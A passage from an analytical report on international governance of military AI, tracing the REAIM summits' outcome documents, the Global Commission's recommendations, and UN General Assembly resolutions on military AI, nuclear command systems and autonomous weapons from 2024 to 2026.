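On 16 November 2024, just over two months after Seoul, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". On the Chinese side, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) also reported the nuclear point, specifying human control "instead of AI".

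Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before. One reporter recalled China's refusal in Seoul and asked whether Beijing had changed its position. Sullivan replied, "I can't speak to their decision-making" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). When pressed, he said only that the two sides had not had this agreement at their previous summit, in November 2023, and had it now. He saw no imminent risk that either country would give AI control of nuclear weapons, and had no assurance that the next US administration would keep to the statement.

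Within weeks of China's refusal to endorse the Blueprint in Seoul, Xi accepted the basic principle that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The refusal therefore does not show that China wanted to let machines make that decision. If the sentence on nuclear weapons was the obstacle, as Just Security states, then either Beijing changed its mind in those weeks or it objected to something more specific than human control of the final decision.

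The most likely explanation is the difference in scope. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A country could satisfy it while letting software assess warnings and transmit orders with very little human involvement. The Seoul sentence also covers those steps, and a government modernising its early-warning and command systems might not want to discuss them in public, let alone accept a standard for them.

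The setting also differed. In Lima, China negotiated with the United States as an equal and agreed to every word. In Seoul, it had to accept or decline a text at a summit whose hosts included three US treaty allies. The evidence does not show which of these explanations is correct, and both may be.

### Other governments that did not endorse

China was one of roughly 30 countries that sent a government representative but did not endorse the Blueprint, according to Lee. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reported that India and Israel were among them too. Neither the foundation nor the news agencies reported a reason from either government. Both countries are outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so the Blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons may have been awkward for them. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because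 they had also declined to endorse the Call, which had no such sentence. Pakistan, another nuclear power outside the treaty, endorsed the Blueprint.

The Japan Times listed Russia among the participants that refused to endorse the Blueprint, apparently by mistake. AFP, The Korea Times and DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) reported that the organisers had not invited Russia, and AFP and DW gave the invasion of Ukraine as the reason. Ukraine, absent from the first summit, endorsed the Blueprint.

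Regional consultations did not guarantee support either. Singapore had hosted the Asian meeting and co-hosted the summit, yet by January 2025 only Brunei and the Philippines among the other members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, had endorsed the text.

Brekelmans accepted that some countries would not endorse the Blueprint, telling Reuters that "we will never have the whole world on board". Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR called it "an incremental step forward" and warned that many countries might not engage if the process went "too fast, too soon". That is a reasonable defence of the cautious wording, but China, which had endorsed the 2023 declaration in The Hague, still did not endorse the Blueprint.

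### Principles without the means to apply them

In the most developed criticism, published by RSIS in January 2025, Manoj Harjani argued that the Blueprint could not advance the governance of military AI unless countries committed resources to it. Endorsing the Blueprint would not give a country the weapons lawyers or testing specialists it lacked. The governments had committed to cooperate on capacity-building but had named no budget, programme or responsible office.

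Harjani's remedies did not require a treaty. Each of the five co-hosts could lead a working group on one subject, such as legal review or data. Governments that had endorsed the Blueprint could pay the Global Commission to support those groups. The organisers could also make the regional consultations permanent. Harjani reasoned that many countries would rather fund work in their own region than a global body over which they had less influence.

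Working groups were realistic, because the Political Declaration, which was just as voluntary, already had them. They also avoid much of Persi Paoli's objection about speed, because a few willing governments can pay for training and share test methods without asking reluctant ones to accept stronger wording. But they depend on a sponsor. The Political Declaration's process stopped after the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security.

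The organisers had already conceded part of the criticism. In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*, South Korea's foreign minister, Cho (2024), called the Blueprint "just the beginning" and said the next task was to turn its principles into concrete actions and develop measures for implementation. He expected the Global Commission's recommendations, due the following year, to help. South Korea, the Netherlands and Kenya were also preparing a UN resolution on military AI. Just Security later reported that the organisers of the third summit recognised that the Blueprint had little practical detail and planned to devote the next outcome document to implementation.

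This met the demand for guidance better than the demand for money and institutions. Cho announced no fund or working groups, and officials in Seoul were still discussing where and when to hold the next summit. When Harjani wrote four months later, they still had not announced a host or date.

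## A Coruña, February 2026: the Pathways to Action

Spain hosted the third REAIM summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. The organisers had planned to hold it in the second half of 2025, and RSIS argues that governments lost some of their momentum during the delay. The outcome document, the Pathways to Action, is the most practical of the three REAIM texts. It goes into more detail than the Blueprint for Action on testing, training and record-keeping, but it does not cover nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

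### What governments asked for in 2025

The five regional consultations began in Seoul in May 2025 and ended in New York in December, eight weeks before the summit. Afina, who attended all five, reports that a large share of the participants wanted governments to apply the principles they already had instead of writing more. They wanted to know, for example, when a person has to take part in the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Some asked whether pressing a button should count as human involvement.

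Countries that buy their military AI from abroad may have no way of knowing what data it was trained on. A developer may, for example, have trained a target-ranking program on satellite images of another region, where schools and barracks look different. Participants, particularly from the Global South, therefore asked for guidance on responsible procurement and for some assurance that suppliers had tested their systems with local data.

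Confidence-building measures were popular in every region. Participants suggested incident reports, which the shipping and cybersecurity sectors already use, and reviews by outside observers. They said the measures had to span geopolitical blocs.

Participants gave conflicting advice on other subjects. Some wanted the next outcome document to stay general, while others thought only a detailed text would help officials at home. They also still disagreed about the meaning of "responsible", which governments had left undefined in The Hague. Some thought it meant that armed forces should not use AI to become more lethal. Others thought that, given the nature of modern warfare, adopting AI was itself responsible, as long as armies complied with international law.

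Nuclear weapons also divided the participants. Several Latin American and Caribbean governments objected to the Blueprint's sentence on nuclear decisions. Their region is a nuclear-weapon-free zone that has long campaigned for a ban on nuclear weapons, and they feared that rules for using AI with these weapons would make the weapons themselves seem legitimate. Participants from other regions saw REAIM as a good informal setting for the subject and called it "low hanging fruit".

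Afina also collected complaints about procedure. A few governments had first seen the Blueprint's text at the summit in Seoul, which left no time for the several levels of approval they needed. Others had no national policy on military AI, or no ministry clearly in charge of it, and did not feel able to endorse an international document first. Many governments that had not endorsed the Blueprint kept coming to the consultations, so Afina concludes that failing to endorse it did not necessarily mean a government was unwilling to engage. However, a significant number doubted that a forum outside the United Nations was the right long-term place for states to deliberate.

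### The Global Commission's report

This time the drafters also had expert advice from the Global Commission, which published its report in September 2025. Yun Byung-se, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired the commission. The 17 other commissioners included Stuart Russell, who had voiced doubts at the summit in The Hague, and the advisers included Jessica Dorsey, a critic of the Call to Action.

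GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) argues for "responsibility by design", which means that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the first plans onwards, and into the organisation that uses it. In the officer's case, a developer designed a ranking that does not show how old each record is, a procurement official accepted it, and a commander allowed two minutes for the list. Most of the mistakes have already happened by the time the officer sees the school in third place. The commissioners want armies to find such faults early because a system's users can seldom fix them.

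They also explain why a human check at the end is often weak. People tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. A machine's first estimate, such as projected casualties, can skew a commander's judgement even after better data arrive. Officers who rely on software for years may lose the ability to make the assessment without it.

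The report has three guiding principles. The first is that military AI must comply with international law and be guided by widely shared ethical principles. The second is that developers and armies must follow structured design and testing processes throughout a system's life, so that humans keep ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions. The third is that the people involved must have the training and institutional support to make informed decisions.

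The commissioners turned these principles into five core recommendations:

1. Base the development and use of military AI on international law and ethical principles.
2. Agree, "at a legally binding level", that the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons should stay under human control.
3. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life, with proper training and rigorous TEVV.
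4. Establish a permanent dialogue among governments, companies and civil society, for which a yearly REAIM meeting could be the starting point.
5. Create a central network of experts to spread knowledge and help countries build up their own expertise.

The nuclear recommendation is less strict than it looks. The commissioners say governments could pursue it through either an international agreement or national policy declarations. A national declaration would not normally bind a government towards other states.

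None of this can have surprised the governments behind the summits. Ministries from every country that has hosted or co-hosted a REAIM summit (Spain, South Korea, the Netherlands, Britain, Kenya and Singapore) sent comments while the commissioners were preparing the report.

### Two days in A Coruña

More than 1,000 people from about 85 delegations took part, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), an article in the Spanish defence ministry's magazine, Revista Española de Defensa. That was roughly half the attendance in The Hague or Seoul. Because of bad weather, the Spanish defence minister, Margarita Robles, missed the opening ceremony, and the foreign minister, José Manuel Albares, did not attend at all. A senior foreign ministry official, Alberto Ucelay, led the closing ceremony instead and called for continuing dialogue between REAIM and the United Nations.

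The organisers planned three groups of sessions, which Just Security described beforehand as covering the technology, its military applications and its governance. The programme that REAIM (2026) issued three days before the summit listed an opening panel on artificial general intelligence (AGI), "agentics" and human control. AGI means AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Agentic systems pursue a goal through many steps without needing an instruction at each one. Two later sessions were about AI and nuclear weapons. As in The Hague, experts discussed this subject at the summit, but governments left it out of the text.

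Five members of the Global Commission presented their report. According to HCSS (2026), the commission's secretariat also ran a workshop the day before the summit on who is responsible for what during the life of a military AI system. Participants tried out a project management chart that lists, for each task, who does the work, who answers for it, who must give advice and who only needs to know.

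The sharpest criticism of the summit was about hype. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) welcomed the opening panel's attention to technical questions but objected to its emphasis on the speed of AI development and to a recommendation made there to shorten military procurement. Throughout the summit, participants talked about "AI solutions" without defining them or naming the problem they were meant to solve. The article blames company marketing and government posturing for a "fabricated fear of falling behind". Procurement is slow partly because engineers need time to establish that a system is safe and meets its technical standards. To show what is at stake, the article cites Gaza, where a UN special rapporteur found that Israel had used AI tools with limited human oversight.

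The word "fabricated" goes too far. AI has improved quickly, and an army that ignores it takes a risk, as governments had acknowledged in the Call. But armies have to test quickly changing systems more often, so the objection to hurried procurement holds even if the enthusiasts are right about the technology. The enthusiasm doesn't seem to have affected the Pathways much. The governments don't recommend faster procurement anywhere in the document, and Just Security praised it for its practical approach.

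### Twenty-one recommendations and one invitation

The text REAIM published has 28 numbered paragraphs, of which the first seven are introductory and the other 21 are recommendations. Press reports, however, mentioned "20 principles". Reporters may have left out paragraph 28, a request to future hosts, or confused the document with the Blueprint, which has 20 points. "Principles" is also an odd word for it, because the governments wrote the document to move beyond principles.

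In paragraph 1, the governments state that military AI can help armies better protect civilians and comply with the law if they apply it properly. The commissioners had been more cautious: they found little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets reduces harm to civilians, and saw more promise in humanitarian uses such as finding safe corridors.

In paragraph 7, which introduces all the recommendations, the governments "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to carry them out. The Blueprint included a similar invitation, but it was to do little more than agree. Most of the verbs that follow the invitation in the Pathways describe work, such as "conduct", "maintain" and "undertake".

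The single invitation includes recommendations that some of its recipients cannot carry out. For example, a university cannot conduct a state's legal review of a weapon, and a campaign group cannot open a crisis line between two armies. The words "as applicable" allow for this, but they also let each government decide which recommendations apply to it.

### Accountability and human judgement

In paragraph 10, the governments recommend ensuring that states and individuals remain accountable for decisions throughout a system's life, "including both actions and omissions". The Blueprint had already ruled out transferring responsibility to machines. Including omissions extends accountability to people far from the battlefield. Suppose the program put the school in third place because nobody had updated a list of buildings for two years. The official who should have ordered the update made no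 decision about the strike, but leaving the list out of date was an omission.

The governments also want to avoid "accountability gaps", which arise when several people contribute to a bad result and each can blame someone else. The officer relied on the program, the developer on the data, and the official on the officer to notice errors. Paragraph 20 encourages clear chains of command and control. It also suggests considering investigations after an operation and digital forensics, which means working out what a computer did from its records. The commissioners had recommended going further by formally mapping everyone's role, much as participants did with the chart at the workshop. The governments did not adopt that idea, so the Pathways offers little help in dividing responsibility among the officer, the developer and the official.

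In paragraph 12, on decision-support systems, the governments list what should determine the degree of human involvement, including the operational context, the system's function and technical characteristics, and the person's training and fatigue. This is more useful than the Blueprint's "appropriate human involvement" because a commander can work through the list. For example, an inexperienced officer choosing targets in a town at the end of a long shift should get more time or a second opinion.

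But if missiles were already in the air, a commander could cite the operational context, under the same paragraph, to justify giving the officer ten seconds. The governments did not say which factor should prevail, or answer the question from the consultations about pressing a button.

In a speech on the opening day, Spain's chief of defence staff, Teodoro López Calderón, called having a "human in the loop" a non-negotiable legal and moral requirement for the Spanish armed forces. The phrase usually means that the system cannot act until a person approves. The Pathways contains no such requirement. It also drops the Blueprint's reference to human judgement and control over the use of force, and mentions autonomous weapons only when naming the UN expert group. The Pathways is therefore weaker than the Blueprint on the issue that matters most to campaigners for a ban.

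### Assurance, risk and testing

Assurance means gathering enough evidence to justify confidence in a system. In paragraph 11, the governments recognise problems such as unreliability, unintended bias and outputs that nobody can explain, and present better assurance as the way to address them. They also warn that adversaries may manipulate data or models. For instance, an enemy might plant false records that make a clinic look like a barracks.

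In the same paragraph, the governments recommend anticipating "fast capability advances that may outpace assurance methods", including AGI or even artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Some participants in the consultations had asked for attention to AGI. The concern is reasonable, because tests for a program that ranks buildings would reveal little about a system that could plan a whole campaign. The governments do not say what an army should do with a system it cannot adequately test, though the obvious answer is not to field it.

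In paragraph 14, the governments only invited others to "consider" risk assessments, although the defence ministry's magazine lists "conducting risk assessments" among the declaration's measures. The commissioners had written "conduct", and had pointed out that armed forces already assess the risks of every other kind of system. It is hard to see why AI should be an exception. The paragraph is better on what the assessments should involve. They should cover legal, humanitarian and operational risks before deployment, and armies should update them as the system, its surroundings and the threats change.

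In paragraph 15, the governments recommend promoting testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) and building its requirements into policy, doctrine and procurement. They also want armies to associate each system with the "defined use cases" in which it has passed its tests. If developers had tested the ranking program only in open country with few civilians, its records would show that limit. The governments do not prohibit a commander from using it in a crowded town, but the commander could not claim to be unaware that it was untested there.

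The requirements should also be proportionate to a system's benefits and risks, so software that orders spare parts would need less testing than software that proposes targets. The Blueprint had hardly set different standards for the two.

### Legal review, records and a responsible officer

In Seoul, governments had only encouraged legal reviews. Paragraph 16 of the Pathways recommends that states "conduct" them for weapons, means and methods of warfare that use AI. The firmer verb changes less than it appears to, because the reviews need only be consistent with a state's existing legal obligations, and parties to Additional Protocol I already had to review new weapons. It is also unclear whether the recommendation covers a program that only ranks buildings. Such a program isn't a weapon, but lawyers could argue that it forms part of a method of warfare.

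The governments also did not recommend repeating a review. The commissioners had advised legal audits after deployment, partly because the law can change, and new checks after significant updates to a system. They also warned that weapons reviews alone may not be enough now that companies do so much of the development.

In paragraph 18, the governments recommend keeping audit trails throughout a system's life, together with mechanisms for reporting incidents. An audit trail is a set of records that lets someone reconstruct what happened. For the strike on the school, a good one would show which version of the program was running, which data it used, what appeared on the officer's screen and when the officer approved the strike. Without such records, investigators could not tell whether the data, the design or the officer was at fault, and the accountability in paragraph 10 would mean little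 in practice.

The governments did not say who should be able to read the records, so an army could keep excellent logs and never show them to a court or a parliamentary committee. The commissioners had also proposed an international repository of AI incidents so that countries could learn from each other's accidents, but the governments did not adopt the idea.

In paragraph 21, Pathways to Action encourages each country to appoint a national contact for military AI, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". This person would coordinate the ministries, help put responsible practices into effect and deal with other governments. The proposal responds to a complaint from the consultations that some governments had no office in charge of the subject, and that separate invitations to different ministries of the same government had caused friction between them. Outsiders can check fairly easily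 whether a country has such an officer, but the governments left open whether the officer can stop a bad purchase.

### Confidence-building and the role of companies

Paragraph 23 contains the fullest list of confidence-building measures in any of the three documents. Governments can share their policies and their methods of legal review and risk assessment, hold joint exercises and seminars, arrange visits to research centres, and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. These measures are all voluntary and subject to national security.

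The crisis arrangements may be the most valuable of these measures. If one navy's uncrewed patrol boat rammed another country's ship because of a software fault, a direct line would let the first government explain the accident before the second retaliated. Yet they are the one measure on the list that governments need only consider.

The commissioners wanted a legally binding agreement to prevent AI incidents. Their precedent was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. They thought it worked because it addressed one specific way that a war neither side wanted could start. An agreement of this kind needs rival states to take part, so the absence of the United States and China weakens paragraph 23 more than most of the text.

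Paragraphs 25 to 28 concern engagement with industry, academia and civil society, but are mostly about companies. In paragraph 25, the governments recommend joint research with industry and universities, for example on interpretability, the study of how an AI model arrives at its outputs. Paragraph 26 is about telling domestic companies what the three REAIM documents contain. In paragraph 27, the governments invite industry to tackle problems in user interface design. A screen that showed the date of each record and flagged conflicting evidence could make it much easier for the officer to question the school's place on the list.

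The commissioners had asked companies for more than the outcome document contains: safeguards against the unlawful reuse of general-purpose systems, early cooperation with the soldiers who would use a product, and a way for employees to raise ethical concerns. Governments that buy AI from abroad had asked for procurement guidance but got only the advice to include TEVV requirements. Some of that guidance may come from elsewhere. UNIDIR (2026) reports that it launched a voluntary framework for responsible industry behaviour at the summit with the UN human rights office, partly to make responsible procurement clearer for governments. Microsoft and Hitachi America were among the collaborators, and UNIDIR was looking for more companies to help develop the framework.

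### Which of the Commission's recommendations survived

RSIS compared the Pathways with the commission's report and found that the governments had generally incorporated the report's three guiding principles but only two of its five core recommendations. The recommendation on law and ethics appears in paragraphs 8, 9 and 10. The one on national policies appears in weaker language in paragraphs 12, 15, 19, 20 and 21. The commissioners wanted policies that "guarantee" human responsibility, but the governments wrote "promote", "emphasise" and "encourage" in several of these paragraphs.

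According to RSIS, the governments left out the expert network, the permanent dialogue and the binding agreement on nuclear decisions. This assessment is slightly too harsh about the network, because the governments recommend regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts in paragraph 24. These could do some of the same work, though without a central body to coordinate them.

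The Pathways to Action leaves out the permanent dialogue entirely. In paragraph 28, the governments call on "upcoming REAIM hosts" to strengthen links with industry, so they evidently expected more summits, but they set no date or interval. Yearly meetings would have been more frequent than the summits so far, which were 19 and then 17 months apart. RSIS suggests that governments are wary of new platforms because of the resources needed to sustain them. The consultations support this, as some participants said they had too little money and staff to join every forum and would rather concentrate on the United Nations.

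RSIS attributes the omission of nuclear weapons to nuclear-armed states not wanting conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That would account for the lack of a binding agreement, but it does not fully explain why the governments dropped the subject, because the United States, France, Britain and Pakistan had all endorsed the non-binding sentence in the Blueprint. GC REAIM also lists China and Russia among the nuclear powers that have accepted human control over the use of these weapons in some form.

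The Latin American and Caribbean objections probably mattered as well. The drafters could expect complaints from governments that thought the sentence restricted nuclear weapons too much and from others that thought it legitimised them. Leaving it out was the easy solution, though no published account shows which complaint mattered more. The sentence had been the most common explanation for China's refusal in Seoul, but China did not endorse the new text either.

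The Blueprint remains in place, and the Pathways say in paragraph 7 that they build on it. States that endorsed the Blueprint are still on record as supporting human control over nuclear decisions, but those that have endorsed only the Pathways have taken no position on the issue.

### Did the texts become more demanding?

The table follows six issues through the three documents, with the number of the relevant point or paragraph and the main verb.

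| Issue | Call to Action (2023) | Blueprint for Action (2024) | Pathways to Action (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | 6: "will work to ensure" that humans remain responsible | 9(c): responsibility can "never" pass to machines | 10: "ensure" that states and individuals remain accountable; 20: "encourage" clear chains of command |
| Nuclear decisions | None | 5: "stress" the need for human control and involvement | None |
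| Legal review | None | 11: "encourage" | 16: "conduct" |
| Testing | 8: "recognise" the danger of too little testing | 10: "commit" to further discussions | 15: "promote" TEVV and "integrate" it into policy and procurement |
| Confidence-building | No specific measures; 8: exchange lessons about risk | 11: "encourage" | 23: "undertake", voluntarily; "considering" crisis communication |
| Role of industry | 16: "invite" companies to contribute to discussions, with a separate appeal to them in the last nine points | Opening sentence: "invite" all stakeholders to support the points | 25: "participate in" joint initiatives; 26: "engage with" companies; 27: "invite" them to improve interfaces |

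The wording on legal review, testing and confidence-building became stronger. In three years, the governments went from recognising that too little testing is dangerous to recommending that armies write test requirements into their contracts. Just Security rightly calls the Pathways more prescriptive than the Blueprint in this respect.

At the same time, the governments promised less in their own name. In the Call, they had promised to work for human responsibility, and in both earlier texts they had committed themselves to further dialogue. The word "commit" does not appear in the Pathways. The governments recognise, note and stress points, then invite everyone, including themselves, to act. This may have allowed the drafters to include so much detail, because a defence ministry can more easily join an invitation to keep audit trails than promise to keep them itself.

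Engineers, testers and procurement officials would also have much more to do under the Pathways than under the earlier texts, while commanders and political leaders who decide on the use of force, including nuclear force, would be accountable for less than under the Blueprint.

The extra detail is still useful to parliaments and journalists, even though governments have not promised to act on it. A member of parliament in an endorsing country can now ask the defence minister who the responsible-AI officer is, or under what conditions the army has tested a particular system. Under the Call, almost the only question that specific was whether the government had published a strategy.

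## Military AI at the United Nations and the future of REAIM, 2024 to December 2026

Soon after the Seoul summit, the Netherlands and South Korea took military AI to the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote. The Assembly had passed several resolutions on the peaceful uses of AI but had never considered its military uses. Until then, governments had discussed those in groups outside the UN, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs web page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. REAIM was one of those groups. Just Security describes the move to the UN as a response to complaints that such groups involved too few states.

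Disarmament resolutions go through two votes. The First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security and includes every member state, votes in the autumn. The full General Assembly then votes on the same text, usually in December. An adopted resolution is a recommendation to governments, so it has no more legal force than a REAIM outcome document.

### The first resolution, 2024

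The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, on 24 December 2024. Parts of the resolution closely follow the Blueprint for Action. It lists the same risks of arms races, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict, and repeats the Blueprint's cautious phrase about measures that "relate to" human judgement and control over the use of force. It does not mention nuclear weapons or REAIM.

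The resolution defined "responsible", which the REAIM governments had never done. Under its definition, responsible military AI includes AI that is "human-centric, accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy" and that armed forces use in compliance with international law. This is a start, although each of those adjectives also needs a definition.

The Assembly also affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system, from before its design to its retirement, including its sale and purchase. The law applies, in the Assembly's words, "to matters governed by it". This wording is close to circular, so governments that disagree about how far human rights law applies in war could all vote for it.

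Most of the other paragraphs only encourage states to assess the implications of military AI, hold discussions and share knowledge with developing countries. The main practical step was to ask Secretary-General António Guterres to collect states' views and report back within a year. He was also to invite views from the Red Cross, campaign groups, scientists and industry. The Assembly asked him to focus on subjects other than lethal autonomous weapons, which it left to the existing expert talks.

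The Assembly adopted the resolution by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Only North Korea and Russia voted against it, as they had in the First Committee, where 165 states voted in favour. According to the Assembly's published roll-call, the United States and China voted yes, as did India and Israel, which had endorsed neither the Call to Action nor the Blueprint. Brazil, South Africa, Austria, Ireland and Hungary, which are not on the list of states endorsing the Call, also voted yes.

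By voting for the resolution in New York, China accepted much the same language on risks, law and human judgement as in the Blueprint it had refused to endorse in Seoul a few months earlier. It therefore had no general objection to that language. But the resolution differed from the Blueprint in two ways that mattered to Beijing: it had no sentence on nuclear weapons, and it came from the UN. So the vote is consistent with both of the main explanations for China's refusal and does not show which is right.

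### The Secretary-General's report and the second resolution

Guterres delivered the report, A/80/78, in 2025. It covers the opportunities and challenges of military AI, existing and proposed norms, and possible next steps. According to Just Security, Guterres recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" at the UN to deal with the subject comprehensively. Such a process would be more lasting than a yearly resolution and could take the form of a group with its own mandate and regular sessions. At a Security Council meeting that September, Guterres said that "Humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm."

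In their second resolution, the Netherlands and South Korea took up the Secretary-General's idea in its mildest form, presumably to keep the support of as many states as possible. The Dutch delegate who introduced it said that the subject had "only grown in relevance" and that strong support the previous year had encouraged the two governments to return. Resolution 80/58 provided for one three-day meeting in Geneva in 2026, where states would informally exchange views on the report. The Office for Disarmament Affairs would then write a factual summary for the First Committee.

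On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Nearly all the earlier supporters stayed, but the United States, Israel and Burundi moved from yes to no, and Argentina from yes to abstention. The total in favour still rose because only 16 members missed the vote, compared with 27 on 24 December 2024.

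The US delegation said the resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology and American forces. It also argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links the vote to President Trump's call for the United States to win a race for global dominance in AI, and to technology executives' complaints about international controls.

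The American objection to "centralized control" makes sense only as a worry about what might follow the three-day informal meeting, which could not control anything itself. That worry had some basis. According to Just Security, the meeting appeared to be preparing the way for an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. But the United States could decline to join any treaty such a group eventually produced, so centralized control over its armed forces was never a realistic prospect.

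### The resolution on nuclear weapons

On the same day, the Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, a text Mexico had introduced on AI in nuclear command, control and communications systems. Leaders depend on them to learn of an attack, consult their advisers and send orders. Klare calls the resolution the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of using AI in these systems.

In the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states give two main reasons for concern. The first is that AI could leave people less time to respond and distort the information they rely on. The second is that it could malfunction, be hacked or produce false outputs, including "hallucinations" (confident statements with no basis in fact). For example, an early-warning program might report a missile attack because someone had tampered with its data. If the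 program had also shortened the time for checking, people would be less likely to catch the error.

The Assembly therefore "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-weapon states without a published policy on the matter to adopt one that explains how people will control these systems in practice and affirms that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". States may choose to tell other governments how they are carrying this out. This language is more direct than that of the REAIM documents.

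The vote on the text was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS notes that all nuclear-armed states either opposed it or abstained. Russia, the United States, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea voted against, which puts China, India and Pakistan among the abstentions.

The French and British votes are the most surprising. In the preamble, the Assembly takes note of their long-standing policy to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions about nuclear weapons. The Blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons uses nearly the same words, which helps explain why both governments could endorse it in Seoul. In the preamble, the Assembly also takes note of the statement Biden and Xi made in Lima, yet the United States voted no and China abstained.

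These governments may still accept human control, the resolution's central principle, but have voted against the text for other reasons. The resolution covers whole command systems, whereas the French and British policy covers only the critical actions within them. It also asks for published policies and repeatedly links the subject to the elimination of nuclear weapons, which the nuclear powers do not want to discuss on Mexico's terms.

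In New York, 118 states, none of them nuclear-armed, voted for Resolution 80/23. Its wording on AI and nuclear weapons was firmer than the sentence that four nuclear-armed states, including the United States, had endorsed in Seoul. Two months after the vote, the Pathways to Action omitted the subject. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) nevertheless describes the resolution as a key platform for further dialogue, and the General Assembly put the item on its agenda for the following year.

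The table gives the full Assembly's votes on these three resolutions and on a fourth, about autonomous weapons, which Austria and other states proposed.

| Resolution | Subject | Date | For–against–abstaining | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79/239 | Military AI | 24 December 2024 | 159–2–5 | North Korea, Russia | Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |
| 80/58 | Military AI | 1 December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |
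| 80/23 | AI in nuclear command systems | 1 December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | 44 states, including China, India and Pakistan |
| Draft L.41 | Autonomous weapons | 1 December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |

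### The United States stops the Disarmament Commission

The United States could not stop the Assembly from passing these resolutions, but it had more power in the UN Disarmament Commission, a deliberative body that also includes all 193 member states. The commission had to agree on its agenda before it could start work. On 6 April 2026, it suspended its opening meeting because the US delegation refused to accept emerging technologies as an agenda item (Flatoff 2026, *UN Disarmament Commission Suspends Meeting over U.S. Objections*).

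The delegation said the commission was the wrong forum for the subject and called for removing the working group on it. It also repeated its accusation that the UN was seeking "centralized governance". A year earlier, the working group had held seven informal meetings and heard from scientific experts without any apparent American objection.

The April session was meant to complete a three-year cycle with recommendations on nuclear disarmament and on emerging technologies in international security. Diplomats instead spent time informally discussing how the commission should work. Adedeji Ebo, a senior UN disarmament official, called the failure "a tangible loss". Germany and Russia both regretted it, although Russia had voted against the resolutions on military AI.

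The dispute was a setback for the plan to move discussion of military AI to the UN, although it was about more than military AI and the commission would have produced only recommendations. A sponsor with 167 votes can get a resolution through the General Assembly, but many of the UN bodies that would have to work out the details operate by consensus, so a single government can stop talks from starting.

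### The Geneva exchanges and the autumn session

The informal exchanges on military AI, scheduled for Geneva in June 2026, did not face the same obstacle because the Assembly had already voted to hold them. According to UNODA, the mandate was for states to share their views on the Secretary-General's report, including existing and proposed norms and next steps. States did not have to agree on anything, which protected the meeting from a veto but limited what it could achieve, since a factual summary does not commit governments to any position in it.

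RSIS had hoped the exchanges would revive some of the momentum lost before A Coruña. It was then up to the First Committee, which was due to receive the summary in its autumn session, to decide on any more formal process.

In the committee that autumn, 163 states voted for a new resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The campaign had counted 156 at the same stage in 2025. The increase of seven could easily be due to the number of delegates in the room, since the 2025 text gained eight votes in the few weeks between the committee and the full Assembly. Support had at least not fallen after a year of American opposition.

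### Autonomous weapons: two more years of talks

The Assembly uses its resolutions on autonomous weapons mainly to put pressure on the expert talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In the 2025 resolution, member states called on the parties to the convention to finish the elements of a possible instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". The experts' mandate was to end in 2026, so the parties had to decide that year what would come next.

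The talks had a Dutch chair, which put the Netherlands at the centre of both this process and REAIM. On 5 September, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 states had reached consensus on a text, as The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. According to AFP, the text defined lethal autonomous weapons and was a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The definition was progress, because three years earlier Dutch ministers had told parliament that states could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was.

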